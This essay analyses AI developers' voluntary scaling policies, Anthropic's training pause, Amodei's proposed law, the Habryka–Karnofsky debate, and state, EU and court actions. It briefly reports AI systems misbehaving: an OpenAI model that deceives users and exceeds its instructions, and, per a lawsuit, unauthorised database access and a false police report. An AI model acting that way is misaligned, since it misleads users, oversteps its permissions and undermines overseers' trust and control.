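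Anthropic's release pause has the closest link to a written commitment. The policy requires filters at least as robust as the original ASL-3 ones, so a release with weaker filters would have broken the company's plan. But Amodei described a higher standard for more capable models, and the policy doesn't define one. The policy also doesn't require the restriction on internal use, only that Anthropic describe its monitoring and the level of risk in its reports.

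The training delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold. Under version 3, meeting the threshold required security projects and other work, but no halt. The exception for a clear lead might have required one, since Anthropic could reasonably have been said to be about to develop a highly capable model. But the exception applied only if there was also clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

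Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time, which would be unnecessary if the policy already required them. Still, Anthropic delayed training to improve security for the weights, which is close to what the old policy would have required at its highest AI research threshold. Karnofsky had thought meeting that requirement could take years. Anthropic gave itself six weeks and will judge in January whether it has done enough.

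These decisions are good evidence against the strictest version of the critics' claim. The companies did not treat the absence of a trigger as a reason to go ahead, and at least some of their staff evidently don't read "if" as "only if". The decisions are also evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for one company to delay alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent at the next opening, according to Nolan, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

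These cases are weaker evidence that discretion can replace a rule. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Outsiders also hear mainly about the stops that companies choose to announce, and rarely about times when staff wanted to stop and managers refused. When a security tool flagged suspicious activity before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff used their discretion to let the test continue.

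A company that stops at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. With a written trigger, outsiders at least know what has to change first. Amodei said that Anthropic would act on whether it was "satisfied", so outsiders will have no published standard in January for judging whether it resumed too early.

### What Amodei would require by law

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His November essay outlines a law to do this. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

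Amodei suggests slowing the pace by either limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Johnson reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

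This is an if-then commitment backed by the government. It would restore the duty to stop that Anthropic removed from its own policy and extend it to Anthropic's American rivals, which answers the main objection to one company pausing alone. Because the risk assessments would start at the training stage, developers would also have to examine models that had not reached a threshold.

The drafting would determine who had the burden of proof. A developer could continue when the evidence was unclear if the federal body had to establish that a pause was warranted, but would have to wait if it had to show that its own safeguards had kept up. Amodei's own condition for ending AI development altogether puts the burden on those who doubt that AI can be built safely. He believes it can, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under affirmative safety, whatever its chief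 executive believed, a developer would have to stop as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was low.

One of Amodei's proposals mostly avoids the question. A company that had trained a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. The wait would not depend on finding a danger or ruling one out, although someone would have to decide which models were significantly more powerful. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for everyone.

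Amodei also writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". A developer whose model caused serious harm could be sued for failing to take reasonable care, even if the model had passed every required test and stayed below every threshold. This would give companies a reason to look for dangers that the law did not list, but courts can award damages only after the harm, and damages would help little after a catastrophe.

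## Whether the commitments helped or displaced stronger rules

Some critics think the years spent on voluntary policies made it harder to pass a law like the one Amodei now wants. In their view, the policies made scaling look managed, so people who might have campaigned for rules binding every company worked on tests and triggers instead. This could be true even if every company had kept its promises.

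In 2023 the defenders had instead predicted that the policies would become a floor for regulation. They also didn't want governments to wait. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the risk was large enough for "a sufficiently competent state" to regulate immediately. By late 2026 there were laws to compare with the prediction.

### Habryka and Karnofsky look back

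Commenting on Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka wrote that people worried about AI had faced a choice about three years earlier. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast, and to seek limits on the computing power companies could use for training. Most of the field's resources, he said, went instead to organisations that could build the tests (the "ifs") and to people inside companies and governments who could write the commitments (the "thens"). He estimated that around 60 percent of talent and funding moved to such plans.

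Habryka thought this had been a bad bet. He saw no movement towards capability triggers in state or federal law, and had not heard a workable proposal for one, because nobody had figured out how to tie government action to a test of a model's capabilities. He said direct measures had at least produced specific bills, citing the liability provisions of SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, and the moratoria on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and others had proposed. He liked liability because it would work like an immediate tax on AI development and fall more heavily on more capable systems. He was less sure about licensing, which he thought might backfire.

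Karnofsky agreed that there had been far less political will than he had hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, only for making companies report large ones. Meanwhile, he thought the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behaved, and he saw significant elements of it in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

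The two were partly answering different questions. Habryka said he used "direct regulation" to mean anything that would slow the growth of capabilities now, including taxes on chips, heavy auditing requirements and tariffs, and that he had not been defending a sudden pause. Karnofsky objected that this compared many tools with one. He suggested comparing explicit attempts to slow AI with attempts to get scaling policies into companies and law, or comparing the two broad approaches. On either comparison, he thought testing and mitigation had made more progress.

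He has a point about the uneven comparison, but his own broad category is generous too. It includes any law that requires companies to disclose their tests, even if no company has to stop scaling as a result. Habryka judges a regulation by how much it slows capability growth, and by that measure the same law achieves almost nothing.

Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about when to pause than their exchange suggests. Karnofsky thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause, because researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models and the world would have been hardly any safer. Habryka would ideally have halted at about the level of capabilities he expects AI to reach in early 2027. He would have supported an earlier pause mainly because it would have made later ones more likely.

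Habryka's figure for diverted effort is an impression, and other participants disputed it. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its current staff had been doing full-time technical safety work before they joined. Another commenter named 14 people connected with METR who had long been in the field and would probably have worked on something related. Habryka also claimed that most safety work at Anthropic had been organised around its policy. When Karnofsky said this didn't sound remotely right, Habryka lowered his estimate to 15 to 20 percent. Some of that work went into security and safeguards, which would be worth having under almost any regulation. We don't know how many of the people who built tests would otherwise have campaigned for laws.

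In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic's policy focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Habryka wanted lawmakers to hear more about catastrophe, so the two complaints would call for different laws.

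### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A large developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

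New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards based on the results of their assessments.

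Habryka was too sweeping when he said there had been no movement in the states, because this law has the outline of an if-then commitment. But the company chooses the capability that triggers the commitment, the safeguards that follow and what to do when the evidence is unclear. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law doesn't require it to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A company could apparently comply with a framework under which it approves a model whenever tests find nothing.

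The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A rule like this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The law imposes duties on developers even for models below every capability trigger, because it applies to all models above the computing threshold. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and normally, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court may have to decide how much this requires of a developer whose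 test results are ambiguous.

The New York law also states that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. So a company that followed its own framework could still be sued if a model below the trigger caused harm. In this sense, the state tolerates such models without certifying them.

Lawmakers in both states had considered stronger rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition in June 2025. The amendment repealed that text and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier draft of SB 53, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent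 audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have required companies to write safety protocols. Lawmakers in both states first combined a company's own plan with an outside limit on risk, and only the plan survived. People who think the commitments displaced stronger rules would expect this outcome, but so would defenders of the commitments who think political will was weak.

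### The EU's stricter code

The EU comes closer to affirmative safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way.

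A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk that include a margin for uncertainty and risk tiers, usually defined by a model's capabilities. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must also look for serious risks beyond the four the code names (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation). This last requirement partly meets Campos's demand for a systematic search.

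| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | It gives the framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where needed |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes, or pay up to $1 million per violation | Yes, or pay up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Yes, if it has signed |
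| Must it judge the risk acceptable before proceeding? | No | No | Yes, by criteria it sets and justifies |
| What applies below every capability trigger? | Reports on new models, incidents and internal risks; protection for whistleblowers | Reports on new models, incidents and internal risks; a disclosure statement filed with the state | Risk assessment, a report to the AI Office and reporting of serious incidents |

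The code requires a company to decide that a model's risk is acceptable even when the model is below the triggers. But a company might base that decision simply on the fact that the model hasn't reached a trigger. Google DeepMind's framework, which deems such models acceptable, shows how easily a company could do this. Whether the code improves on a voluntary policy will depend on how often the AI Office rejects weak justifications.

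The laws have also affected company policies. The lower level of harm in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, matches New York's definition of catastrophic risk.

Karnofsky is therefore right that the test-and-mitigate approach reached the law, most clearly in Europe. Habryka can fairly reply that the EU's duties apply to every sufficiently large model, whether or not it has a dangerous capability, which is why he counted the AI Act as closer to direct regulation. He is also right that none of these legislatures wrote its own capability trigger, and the American laws leave the default rule to the company.

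### A statement and a lawsuit

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a wide range of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. Critics of AI companies had already argued that safety policies reassure outsiders, and the signatories apply that argument to Anthropic specifically.

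The statement's only request is that people "reject" what it calls Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. It proposes no law, no limit on training and no standard that developers would have to meet. That may be why people with different views could sign it. Anthony Aguirre, David Krueger and Connor Leahy, who had all criticised scaling policies in 2023, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved without agreeing on who should bear the burden of proof.

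*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November and that Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the share sale. The statement evidently didn't deter enough investors to matter. A $1 million fine for breaking a safety framework is very small compared with that sum.

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the filing date. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable systems.

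Such an order would bind immediately, without anyone first having to find a dangerous capability. It would apply even to a developer with a strong safety case, although that developer could later present its evidence and ask the court to change the order. Someone would also have to decide whether one system is more capable than another, which is hard when a model improves at some tasks and gets worse at others.

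Even this order, which would ban more capable systems, would leave those below its threshold on sale, including the existing systems that the plaintiffs blame for real harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the July breach at OpenAI.

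To get an order that shifts the burden of proof, the plaintiffs must first persuade a judge that the companies' conduct breaks the law. They rely heavily on the companies' own words, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) quotes their argument that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

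If the suit succeeds, it will show that a court can do directly what years of work on triggers did not. But companies may also become more guarded in what they publish about risk. Anthropic's lawyers have a new reason to want its public reports to be less candid, although its 2026 policy depends heavily on that candor.

### What would have happened otherwise

We can't observe what would have happened since 2023 without scaling policies. The policies also appeared as public concern about AI was growing, so it is hard to tell whether they caused later laws, weakened them or just came first. Habryka can therefore see a statute as a weaker substitute for a rule that never passed, while Karnofsky can see the same statute as one that might not exist without the policies.

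The order of events is some evidence against displacement. California's legislature passed SB 1047 almost a year after the first scaling policy, so the policies had not satisfied most legislators. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, with too little regard for how people used them. He didn't argue that the companies already had the risk under control.

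The advocates had also pursued stronger rules. The bill analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three sponsors, and two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had earlier sponsored SB 1047, the stronger bill. They turned to disclosure after the veto.

New York's records are more ambiguous. In the findings of the amended RAISE Act, legislators write that the major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. They conclude that disclosure must be mandatory. Here lawmakers clearly cited company policies as a reason to do more, as the defenders predicted. Yet the same amendment removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The findings give no reason for the removal, and the governor may have wanted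 to match California or avoid a fight with the industry.

Drafts, hearing transcripts and lobbying letters could help explain such decisions. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047 so that the state would mostly act after a catastrophe and companies would design their own precautions. If legislators accepted changes like these because they trusted Anthropic's policy, that would be good evidence of displacement, unless they would have made the same changes for a company with no policy. Interviews with the people who negotiated New York's amendment might show whether trust in companies' policies influenced it.

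Testing the claim about diverted effort requires different records. Funders could publish how much they gave, before and after September 2023, to campaigns for binding rules and to work on tests and company policies. If money for campaigns fell as money for tests rose, that would support Habryka's claim, especially if grant-makers had written that company policies made campaigning less urgent. It would also help to know what METR's unsuccessful applicants did instead.

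Support for data-centre moratoria is weak evidence that safety researchers could have won strict laws by arguing about extinction. Habryka himself thinks many of these proposals come partly from mistaken beliefs about environmental harm, but mostly from a general sense that AI is frightening. That kind of support can grow without help from safety researchers. The failure of strict laws to pass also doesn't show that a better-funded campaign would have failed.

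Governments have also intervened without waiting for a settled system of triggers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release. By 30 June, the government had lifted those restrictions but was limiting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Both actions came after Karnofsky wrote that direct attempts to slow AI had little traction. They show that voluntary policies had not made officials unwilling to act, though restricting one product for about three weeks is a much smaller step than limiting development.

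By September the government was again relying on companies' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord under which companies commission outside safety checks, with no mandatory timetable or penalty. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, but ABC News attributes his support for rapid development to competition with China, so he might well have preferred voluntary measures even if scaling policies had never existed.

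The Democrats won back Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, so the 2023 prediction may soon be tested better. If legislators start from the companies' existing frameworks and add an externally set limit on risk or a duty to stop, the frameworks will have served as a minimum for stronger rules to build on. If legislators require only disclosure and cite the frameworks as the reason, Habryka's case will be much stronger.
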